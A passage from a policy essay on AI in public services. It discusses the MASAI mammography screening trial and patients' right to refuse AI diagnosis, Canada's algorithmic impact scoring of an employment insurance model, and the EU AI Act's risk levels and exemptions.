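The fall in interval cancers is less certain than the rise in detection. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

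The researchers set out to show only that AI support was not much worse, which they defined in advance as causing at most 20% more interval cancers. The result met this standard. The limit was itself a proportionality judgement. The researchers considered the saving in work when they set it, so they were in effect prepared to accept up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for a lighter workload. The AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers, but another programme that copies the method should discuss the limit openly with the women it screens.

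The benefit of finding the extra cancers is also uncertain. Radiologists using AI would find 141 more at screening, but only 21 fewer would appear before the next screening. Without AI, the other 120 would have been found later or never. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never have caused harm, so treating them harms women without any benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, and most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. This makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation for most of the increase, but the next screening rounds will provide better evidence, because they should find fewer cancers if AI is finding them earlier.

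The trial took place at a single reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the scores are equally reliable across ethnic groups. They are keeping the mammograms to test updated versions of the software on them. This is a sensible safeguard because a manufacturer can change the software after a clinic adopts it.

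### How women could decline

The clinics told women about the trial in the screening invitation and in text message reminders, which linked to a website with details in Swedish and English. At her appointment, a woman could decline to take part and receive the usual two readings instead. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 (0.2%) declined. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent.

Silence is weak evidence of agreement, as the Essex school canteen case showed, and some women probably never opened the link. But a woman who refused received care no worse than she would have had before the trial, and those who took part could leave later and have their data removed.

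She might not keep this choice if AI-supported reading became routine. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading*, points out that patients' traditional rights do not include a specific right against automated medical decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, but it may not help her much because a radiologist decides whether to recall her. Whether she gets a second reader does depend on the score alone, but she would have to argue that this affects her as significantly as being refused a loan.

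Under English law, patients can refuse a treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, it is less clear that they can stop a hospital from using AI to analyse their tissue samples, because the law generally leaves the choice of tests and methods to professionals. Similarly, a woman having a mammogram consents to the X-ray but does not usually choose who examines it.

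### The case for a right to refuse

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Under this right, a patient could insist that a physician make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, but could not insist on a scanner without AI.

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm give three reasons for such a right. The first is that physicians help patients work out what they want and act on it. A woman with an in situ cancer has to weigh surgery against the chance that the cancer would never have harmed her, and a good doctor adapts the explanation to her fears and circumstances. The second is that AI systems may be biased and nobody can fully explain their results. The third concerns society. A woman may believe that the software is accurate and still refuse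 it because she does not want a health service that depends on machines. Ploug and Holm consider this the best justification. On this view, the right protects the patient as a political actor, as long as her concerns are rational and meet the standards of public debate.

The first reason applies more to the conversation after a recall than to reading mammograms, because a woman at a screening does not normally meet the radiologists. The second applies to both, though it is also a reason for better testing. The third reason's condition is awkward, since a clinic would have to judge whether a patient's political or religious objection was rational enough. Basing the right on her autonomy would be simpler, because autonomy already allows her to refuse treatment for reasons her doctor thinks are bad.

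### Harm, cost and unequal access

One objection to letting patients refuse AI is that refusal harms them. On the trial's figures, a woman who insists on two readers without AI gives up about a one in 700 chance that this screening will find a cancer it would otherwise miss. She is also free to skip the screening altogether, which would be a much greater loss, so it would be odd to override her refusal of AI. Many respondents to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* thought doctors should respect even an unwise refusal of AI. The objection from harm is stronger if the software is much more accurate than doctors are, because the patient is then asking a doctor to provide care the doctor knows to be inferior.

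Workload is a more difficult problem, because if patients have a right to refuse AI, someone else must do the work. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026), on large language models in medicine, treats patients' claims to refuse as weaker when they would require a hospital to maintain parallel staff or systems. Refusals would add little work under MASAI's method. If women refused at the same rate as in the trial, a programme screening 100,000 women would need about 150 extra readings, or three hours of a radiologist's time. Even if a tenth of the women refused, the extra readings would take about 184 hours, a tenth of the time the method saves.

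These low figures depend on radiologists still reading every image. If a clinic let software clear low-risk images without a radiologist, it would have to employ radiologists, and keep them in practice, largely for the women who refused. One respondent in the PEG-AI survey asked whether patients could still refuse once human readers had lost their skills or were no longer available. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* (2026) argues that the right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A health service should therefore decide how it will handle refusals before it gives up the radiologists needed to honour them.

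The third reply concerns fairness to other patients. Where radiologists are scarce, the time they spend on people who refuse AI makes others wait longer. If the hospital charges for human readings, only those who can pay will have the right to refuse AI in practice. Even without a charge, well-staffed hospitals can honour refusals more easily than a rural clinic can. These are good reasons to limit the right when it would delay urgent care for others, but they don't justify abolishing it in a programme where it takes up three hours of radiologists' time a year.

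Patients also cannot opt out of some systems. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of software that scans hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Typically, neither patients nor clinicians can switch it off for one person. The hospital must ensure such a system is safe and fair, because telling patients about it does not make poor care acceptable.

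### A second opinion instead

Ploug and Holm themselves see three weaknesses in the right to refuse. A patient can use it to avoid an AI error but not to correct one. She gives up the benefits of AI along with the risks. As the benefits grow, fewer people will be willing to use the right. Ploug and Holm therefore also want the health service to be required to arrange a second opinion on an AI diagnosis for patients who want one.

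This second opinion does not have to come from a doctor. If doctors who work with AI defer to it or lose their own skills, their opinion may not be independent. A separately developed AI system could provide a more independent check and would cost less. The original system could not check itself, because it would give the same answer to the same data. Ploug and Holm even think patients should be able to choose a fully automated diagnosis if it is likely to produce a better result.

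In screening, a second opinion could be quick, since one more reading takes little more than a minute. But a woman would first need to know that there was something to question, and a letter that says only that her mammogram was clear does not tell her whether one radiologist read it or two. Of the four things that Ploug and Holm say patients should learn about an AI system, the most useful to her would be how it shares the work with health professionals. The other three are how it uses data, what biases it may have, and how well it performs.

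More recently, Ploug and colleagues have called for a set of patient rights that includes explanation, consent and a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. Ploug argues there that patients differ in how they value accuracy, freedom from bias and the role of AI in their care. A regulator that approves one system for everybody cannot account for these differences.

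### The German Ethics Council's test

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) judges AI by whether handing a task to a machine widens or narrows people's scope for action. The value at stake is what it calls "human authorship", meaning that people originate their own actions and can guide them by principles they have chosen. Human authorship is close to self-determination, but the test covers doctors as well as patients and requires identifying whose scope grows and whose shrinks.

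The test gives a mixed result for MASAI. A woman whose cancer is found early has more treatments to choose from. Radiologists are spared monotonous work, but they may lose skills. Most of those in the trial read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If the total fell by 44%, either a radiologist who reads 5,000 would read about 2,800, or fewer radiologists would do the work. The council sees this loss of skill as a particular risk and recommends targeted training to counter it.

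The council made nine recommendations for medicine, and several bear directly on screening:

- If careful studies show that an AI application is better than conventional treatment, all relevant groups of patients must have access to it.
- Developers must choose data that reflect patients' age, sex, previous illnesses and, where relevant, ethnicity.
- Systems must present results in a way that counteracts automation bias and prompts doctors to check whether they are plausible.
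- The more AI replaces human activity, the more clinics must inform and support patients. They must not use it to cut staff or devalue conversation with patients.
- AI must not fully replace doctors, even where staff shortages are severe.

MASAI's method satisfies the last of these because a radiologist always decides. It only partly satisfies the one on automation bias, because the radiologists read each image before they saw the AI's marks but already knew the AI's score. The council also opposes excessive caution. It holds that clinics owe their patients access to a superior method, and complains that very restrictive interpretations of data protection law can keep useful AI out of clinics. This does not mean that a clinic may impose the method on a woman who declines it.

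### When the affected person gets the benefit

In breast cancer screening, the woman who runs the risk that a single reader misses her cancer also gets the better chance of having it found early. By contrast, when the London police scan a crowd, they scan almost everyone who walks past, while the direct benefit goes mostly to victims and possible future victims. AI also adds little intrusion in screening, because the woman came to the clinic to be screened and radiologists would have examined her image anyway.

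Efficiency therefore has more weight at the balancing step. Most of the harm and most of the benefit here concern the same woman's health, so they are easier to compare than privacy and money, which critics of balancing say have no common unit. She can also weigh them herself, unlike a household in a SyRI district. The AI-supported method is cheaper, and it also found more cancers than two readers did.

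The saved hours can also benefit patients, whereas Serco's face scanners mainly saved the company money. In a statement quoted by AJMC, Gommers argues that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. If a radiologist needed an hour to assess each woman recalled, the 1,840 hours saved would cover most of the 2,093 assessments in a programme screening 100,000 women.

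However, a programme can benefit women as a group without benefiting each of them. Some women have surgery for an in situ cancer that would never have harmed them, and others have a cancer that goes undetected but that a second reader would have caught. These women are harmed and get nothing in return. Because nobody can identify them in advance, a programme has to keep counting interval cancers and examining what kinds of cancer it finds.

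Whether the saved time is a benefit also depends on how the hospital uses it. The trial measured the number of readings, not waiting times, and a hospital could use the same saving to cut posts. The hospital should count the saved hours in favour of the software only if it commits them to patients.

A benefit to the patient does not replace her consent. Doctors need consent even for an operation that would almost certainly help, so the benefit is a good reason to offer AI-supported reading as the standard method, with a simple way to decline, but not to make it compulsory. The benefit also justifies only the use that produces it. If a clinic passed a woman's risk scores to an insurer, she would still bear the risk, but the insurer would benefit.

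## Canada's scoring of government systems

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system in decisions about people, its staff score the system with a questionnaire. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines how closely people must supervise it.

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government runs itself, requires this scoring under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments have developed or bought since April 2020. It applies to software that assists officials as well as software that decides alone, so a department cannot avoid it by having an employee confirm each result, as companies once hoped to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

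### How the points add up

The current questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department mitigates that risk.

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged groups among the clients, need for new legal powers | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who answers for it | 17 |
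| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, use of protected characteristics | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of administrative decision | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health, finances and the environment, and how lasting and reversible they are | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias and accuracy | 55 |
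| **Total risk** | | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department asked, when, and what it did with the answers | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, reasons for decisions, appeals, privacy | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. Fewer points earn no deduction. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

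The deduction can change whether a person has to make the final decision. A system with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a person must make it. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 83.3, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II, where software may decide alone. Audit trails earn mitigation points, so good record-keeping can help remove the requirement for a human decision-maker. This exchange is defensible if the records let someone find and correct mistakes, but it helps the affected person only if somebody reads them.

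### What each level requires

The table gives the main requirements from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as amended in 2023.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | Two qualified experts, or an article |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Notice and published documentation | As Level III |
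| Explanation | A general explanation on a website | A personal explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service and every regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Training | None | Documentation for staff | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof that staff completed them |
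| Approval | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

Even a system with the maximum score may go ahead if ministers approve it, whereas the EU's AI Act bans some uses altogether.

The Treasury Board amended the directive again in 2025. The consultation draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), mostly proposed stricter requirements for the two lower levels. Level I systems would also need a notice and some staff training, an assistant deputy minister would have to approve systems at both levels, and people would have to be able to override the software. The draft removed the option of publishing an article instead of consulting experts. It kept the requirement for a human decision at Level III and above.

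### A model that closes benefit recalculations

Employment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that predicts, for older claims, whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department wants to close the cases where the model predicts no change so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

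The department's answers produced 30 risk points:

| Area | Answers that earned points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Service would not be timely or efficient without the system (2) | 2 |
| Algorithm | None, since the method is neither secret nor hard to explain | 0 |
| Decision | Social assistance (1) | 1 |
| Impact | Partial automation (2), reversible effects (1), brief effects (1), "little to no impact" on each of five interests (5) | 9 |
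| Data | Personal information (4) in decisions about the same people (2), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), classification, control and collection of the data (4) | 18 |
| **Total** | | **30** |

It also claimed 29 mitigation points, for example 2 for an appeals process and 2 for letting officers override the model.

The department used an older, shorter questionnaire. Its maximum scores appear to be 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, as in the 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. With those maximums, the mitigation score was 63%, too low for the deduction, and the risk score was 30 out of 126, or 23.8%. This made the model a Level I system, so the department didn't have to get a peer review or notify claimants, and the model could close cases without an officer.

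Different answers to two questions could have raised the system to Level II. The department rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact", although it described the worst case as closing a claim that should have led to a higher benefit. It could have answered "high" instead, and called the effects "likely reversible" rather than "reversible", because a claimant who doesn't know about the mistake will not ask anyone to correct it. If each step up these scales adds one point, those answers would raise the total from 30 to 33, or 26.2%, which is in Level II.

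An expert would then have to review the model. The department would have to tell claimants about it, analyse how it affects different groups, explain individual refusals and give its staff documentation. The department would still not need an officer to look at each case before closing it, because that requirement begins at Level III, which the model would reach at about 65 points.

The department could also return to Level I without changing the model. Eight more mitigation points would qualify it for the 15% deduction, lowering its score from 33 to 28, or 22%. The department had answered "no" when asked whether it had analysed the data for effects on different groups. That analysis would have earned points towards Level I, where the directive does not require it.

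### Efficiency has almost no effect on the score

The department's reasons for automating, its backlog and lower costs, did not affect the score. Neither did its answers that the system would be very effective and that it had considered alternatives without automation. The only efficiency answer that counted was the one about not deploying the system. It added 2 points of risk, probably because an office that depends on software has more to lose when the software fails.

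A department therefore cannot use a large saving to argue for lighter safeguards. This prevents departments from counting efficiency gains twice, as the benefits office in the first section might have been tempted to do.

The Canadian score covers only part of the proportionality test. Alexy's weight formula weighs the intrusion against the benefit, while the Canadian score estimates the intrusion and matches safeguards to it. If their risks are the same, a model that saves ten minutes a year gets the same level as one that clears the whole backlog. The score also doesn't depend on necessity, which is whether a less intrusive method would work as well. A few fixed rules might have picked out most of the recalculations that change nothing, and the department did not have to show that its model did better.

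The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recognised part of this problem in its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which concluded that the directive did not properly consider the justification for automating. Its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the resulting changes in April 2023, including new questions about a department's reasons for automating. Departments must now write down a justification, which is useful to a journalist or a court, but nobody has to find it convincing before the system starts.

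The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are in practice. That could supply the evidence of benefit that was missing in the SyRI case. But in the winter of 2024–25, more than five years after the directive took effect, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed guidance on this duty as "upcoming".

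### Departments score themselves

The people who complete the questionnaire usually want the system to go ahead, and they know that a higher level means more work. The employment insurance assessment suggests how this can affect their answers. One paragraph about reducing the backlog appears seven times, including where the department explains why the model would have little effect on claimants' rights, equality and privacy. The department also said that the model connects to other IT systems, which added 4 risk points, but it received a mitigation point for saying that the information stays in a closed system with no such connections. These answers are hard to reconcile, and they suggest that nobody read the form critically before the department published it, although correcting the second would not have changed the level.

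The instructions also tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, it favours the department, because the less the department knows about its system, the lower the level may be. The Hague court did the opposite with SyRI when it counted missing information against the government.

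The Treasury Board relies mainly on peer review to check departments' answers. Reviewers who use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* have to say whether the department answered accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, published in January 2025, is meant to make the reviews more consistent.

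This is a good check on a system scored at Level II that should be at Level III. It doesn't catch systems wrongly scored at Level I, which is the most tempting mistake, because the 2023 rules don't require a reviewer at that level. The team responsible for the questionnaire helps departments that ask, but departments don't have to work with the team, and the quality of their assessments varies, according to interviews in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. A simple remedy would be for the team to rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

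The 2024 draft would instead require a senior official to approve each assessment. The department would also have to send the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent before using it. The current questionnaire refers to a second reporting duty that was not in the 2023 directive, so the summary requirement seems to have been kept in some form. It gives people elsewhere in government a chance to object, though a summary written by the same department may repeat the assessment's mistakes.

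Publication helps too. Anyone can read the employment insurance answers and find the contradiction, which was impossible with SyRI's secret risk model.

### A serious harm to a few people

Adding points together treats different kinds of risk as interchangeable. In the older questionnaire, the data questions supplied 18 of the model's 30 points. Drawing data from several sources added 4 points, and if each step on the impact scales adds one point, a "very high" effect on people's rights would also have added 4, though a lawyer would hardly consider the two equally serious.

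The department reported that the employment insurance model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If this means that nine in ten closed claims needed no change, 100,000 closures would include 10,000 mistakes. Some claimants would keep money they should have repaid, and others would lose money they were owed. The loss may be trivial for most of them and serious for a few, but the department gives a single answer for everyone.

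Even if the department had answered for the worst case, the system might not have reached Level III. On the same assumption about the scales, rating the economic effect as very high, irreversible and permanent would add 9 points and bring the total to 39, or 31%. That is Level II, where the model may still close the claim without an officer. The department would presumably also have to say that the stakes were very high, which would add more points. But the whole project area had only 25 points left, about as many as the system would need to reach Level III.

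Germany's Constitutional Court avoids this problem in its rules for police data analysis, because one sufficiently intrusive feature can trigger the strictest threshold even if the others are harmless. Canada could do the same by requiring a human decision whenever a department describes a possible effect as very high or irreversible. Departments would have a stronger motive to avoid those answers, so the rule would work only with outside checks.

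The current questionnaire has more questions about the system and the algorithm, and it covers how well a system performs for clients with different combinations of personal characteristics. A department that answers these carefully is more likely to notice a problem that affects a small group. Each area's share of the available risk points has changed less. Data still has the largest share, at 33%, and impact has 31%.

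### What say affected people have

Claimants had little part in the employment insurance assessment. The department consulted its own legal, privacy, policy and communications staff but nobody outside the government, which probably lost it one mitigation point, since consultation was worth 2 in total. One question covered autonomy, equality, dignity and privacy together. No question was about whether a claimant could choose to have an officer decide instead.

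The department provided some protection by having officers check random samples of the closed claims and recalculate any claim the claimant asks about. Recalculation on request gives claimants influence, but only if they know there is something to ask about. At Level I, the 2023 directive did not require the department to tell them that a model was closing recalculations. A general explanation on a website is unlikely to reach someone whose old claim has been dormant for a year.

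Giving notice at Level I, as the 2024 draft proposed, would therefore do more for self-determination than most of the other changes. The draft also required departments to record complaints and overrides, act on what they learn, and make sure people can challenge decisions quickly and easily. Consultation now counts for 10 of 77 mitigation points, or 13%, compared with 4% before. A department can still earn the deduction without consultation, because it needs 62 points and the other measures provide up to 67.

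In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada asked for much heavier oversight of advanced AI, including continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It compares the necessary safeguards with those in aviation and nuclear power. The comparison seems excessive for a model that sorts old benefit claims, but it is more reasonable for systems at Level IV.

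### Systems without an assessment

Published assessments cover quite different kinds of software. The Government of Canada's open data portal has assessments for the triage of visitor visa applications, the app that checked travellers' proof of vaccination, and a border agency app that uses facial recognition for remote reporting. In March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) added an assistant that searches pay rules for staff who handle civil servants' pay. At least some departments therefore assess fairly modest tools.

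The portal gives an incomplete picture of the government's AI, partly because the directive does not cover all of it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the directive applies only where a system contributes to an administrative decision, one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Systems in a test environment are exempt. The 2023 version also excluded several bodies that report to Parliament, including the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner, but the 2024 draft deleted this list. The OECD reports that the government compiled an early register of its AI systems from access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as the assessments.

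Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into line with the amended directive, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. At the same time, the government was planning to cut about 40,000 public service jobs. Such cuts make automation more attractive and leave fewer people to supervise it.

Enforcement is mostly internal. The 2023 directive let the Treasury Board respond to violations with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. But Mabkhout argues in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that instruments like the directive are not truly legally binding. If a department skipped the assessment, a person challenging its decision may therefore find it hard to win in court on that ground alone, and would do better to argue that the decision itself was unfair.

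## The EU AI Act's risk levels

In the AI Act, EU legislators decided in advance which uses of AI to ban and which need close oversight, so a provider mostly finds its product's risk level by looking it up on their lists. A Canadian department instead finds its system's impact level by answering questions about that system. A German expert body had recommended a method closer to Canada's.

### The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

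The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year to propose ethical benchmarks and specific measures. The commission delivered its opinion in October 2019. It named self-determination as one of its principles and understood it to include informational self-determination (Data Ethics Commission, 2019).

The Data Ethics Commission also considered how software affects the self-determination of the person who formally decides. It called a decision "algorithm-driven" if a human makes it but the software's output restricts that human's real ability to choose. For example, a bank employee who refuses almost everyone with a low SCHUFA credit score makes algorithm-driven decisions. The commission wanted extra protection for the people affected, because such software may influence their lives almost as much as software that decides alone.

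The commission's scheme bases the amount of oversight on a system's "criticality", meaning how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm could be. Severity depends on factors such as the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the damage to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on the software's role in the decision and on whether anyone can reverse the effects. It can also matter whether the state runs the system and how much market power a private operator has.

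| Level | Potential for harm | Possible example | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Software that sorts holiday photos | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | A shop's pricing software | Notice that an algorithm is in use, a published risk assessment, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Software that ranks job applicants | As Level 2, and possibly a licence before use |
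| 4 | Serious | A credit score that most lenders rely on | As Level 3, and possibly publication of the factors and their weights, or a live connection for the regulator |
| 5 | Untenable | Total digital monitoring of a person | A complete or partial ban |

The same software can move between levels. A ranking tool used by one small firm might belong at Level 2. If most large employers in a country bought it, an applicant it underrated would have few other places to apply, so Level 4 would fit better. The commission therefore wanted legislators to develop a single set of criteria for assigning every system to a level, and to put the scheme into an EU regulation.

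The AI Act kept the approach of setting stricter rules for riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The law bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk and imposes almost no requirements on minimal-risk systems. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must meet transparency requirements, and high-risk systems must meet many more.

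The AI Act dropped the common criteria for assigning each system to a risk level, most of the middle levels, the live connection for regulators, and the duty to publish a risk assessment for every system with some potential for harm. It does not require a general licence either. Most providers whose products are on the high-risk list check their own compliance, although some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

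The Act also has a narrower scope, since the Data Ethics Commission regarded AI as one of many kinds of algorithmic system and wanted rules for all of them. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider must first determine whether its product is an AI system, because some automated decision-making systems are not. A system like SyRI might therefore fall outside the Act if officials had written all its rules by hand, regardless of how many households it examined.

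### Weighing in advance

Prohibiting a practice settles the balancing step for everyone, rather than case by case. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras to build face databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An employer cannot justify emotion recognition by showing that it raises sales, because the law makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

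The ninth ban shows how legislators carry out such a test. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added it to the AI Act in July 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The legislators acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but considered it proportionate because it protects other people's rights and is closely tailored. For intimate images, it excludes cartoons and anything the person shown has agreed to. If a provider did not build its system for such images, the ban applies only if the system can foreseeably produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban also depends directly on self-determination, because the same image of an adult may be legal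 or illegal depending on whether that person consented.

For high-risk systems, the legislators decided who needs close oversight but not whether a particular use is justified. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list in Annex III of the Act, which names specific uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
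- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

The Act also classes AI as high-risk under Annex I when it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

The Annex III list is exhaustive, and the European Commission can change it only under conditions set out in the Act. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. A provider cannot lower the class by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the class. The fixed list has gaps. Software that helps private landlords choose tenants is not on it unless it assesses creditworthiness, although being refused a flat can do more harm than being refused a small loan.

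### Live face recognition by the police

In one of its prohibitions, the Act hands part of the weighing back to national authorities. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions, which apply only in countries that choose to adopt them in national law. The police may use such a system if this is strictly necessary to

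- search for missing persons or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation,
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, or
- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

For the third purpose, the legislators started from the 32 offences in the earlier EU law on the European arrest warrant, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*. They took into account that live identification would be necessary and proportionate for some of these offences far more often than for others.

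Even for a permitted purpose, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time, place and people. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and do the same for the consequences of using it for everyone concerned. In the Bridges case, by contrast, the English Court of Appeal weighed the effect on a single passer-by. Under *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, the police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, although in an emergency they can register it afterwards.

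Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding each time they use real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The court or authority must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's *Recital 35* allows police to start without prior approval only in justified urgent cases. The text of Article 5 published by the compliance company Prighter then gives them 24 hours to submit the request. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results.

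Suppose a girl has been abducted and her phone was last active near a railway station. A judge could allow cameras at the station for one evening to look for her. If the police asked to scan every station in the country for a month, the judge would have to refuse or narrow the request. No judge could allow cameras to catch pickpockets at a Christmas market, even if they would prevent 200 thefts, because ordinary theft is not on the list.

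The ban covers only live identification. Searching stored faces after the event, as the Viennese police did with the protest photograph, falls into the high-risk class. Once the high-risk rules apply, the police will generally need a court or an administrative authority to approve a search for a suspect within 48 hours at the latest. They will not need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offence, which may be what happened in Vienna.

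### The exemption for systems without significant risk

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must also meet at least one of four conditions. The system may

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories,
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter,
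- detect deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, for instance by pointing out that a teacher has marked one class unusually strictly, or
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's papers.

The exempt systems are mostly tools that save time without influencing the decision. They do little harm to anyone's rights, so imposing the full set of duties on them would be disproportionate. A system that profiles people, however, always remains high-risk.

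The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, as the law firm Freshfields notes, and has an obvious interest in concluding that it does. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the Digital Omnibus, would have ended the registration requirement for exempt systems. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would tempt providers to claim the exemption wrongly. The European Parliament and Council kept registration but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of why the provider considers its system harmless. Outsiders can therefore still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but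 they can no longer see its reasons.

### Oversight and impact assessments for high-risk systems

Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires oversight measures for high-risk systems to be proportionate to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and its context of use. Canada's directive requires a human decision from Level III upwards, whereas the AI Act leaves the form of oversight open. If software rejects job applicants by itself, someone should check the rejections before the letters go out. If it only ranks applications and a recruiter reads all of them, it may be enough for her to know how the ranking tends to go wrong.

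The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies what the deployer must do. This division is practical, but the provider knows the software better than the context in which the deployer uses it. A provider that assumes recruiters have enough time may specify a review that fails in an office with 3,000 applications to process by Friday. The evidence on loan officers and recruiters gives little reason to assume that people will make up for a poorly designed review.

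The Act also considers whether the burden of oversight is proportionate. If a remote biometric system identifies someone, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. For policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may waive the second confirmation where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a shortage of staff would not be a good enough reason for a government to waive it.

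Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and for how long, whom it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

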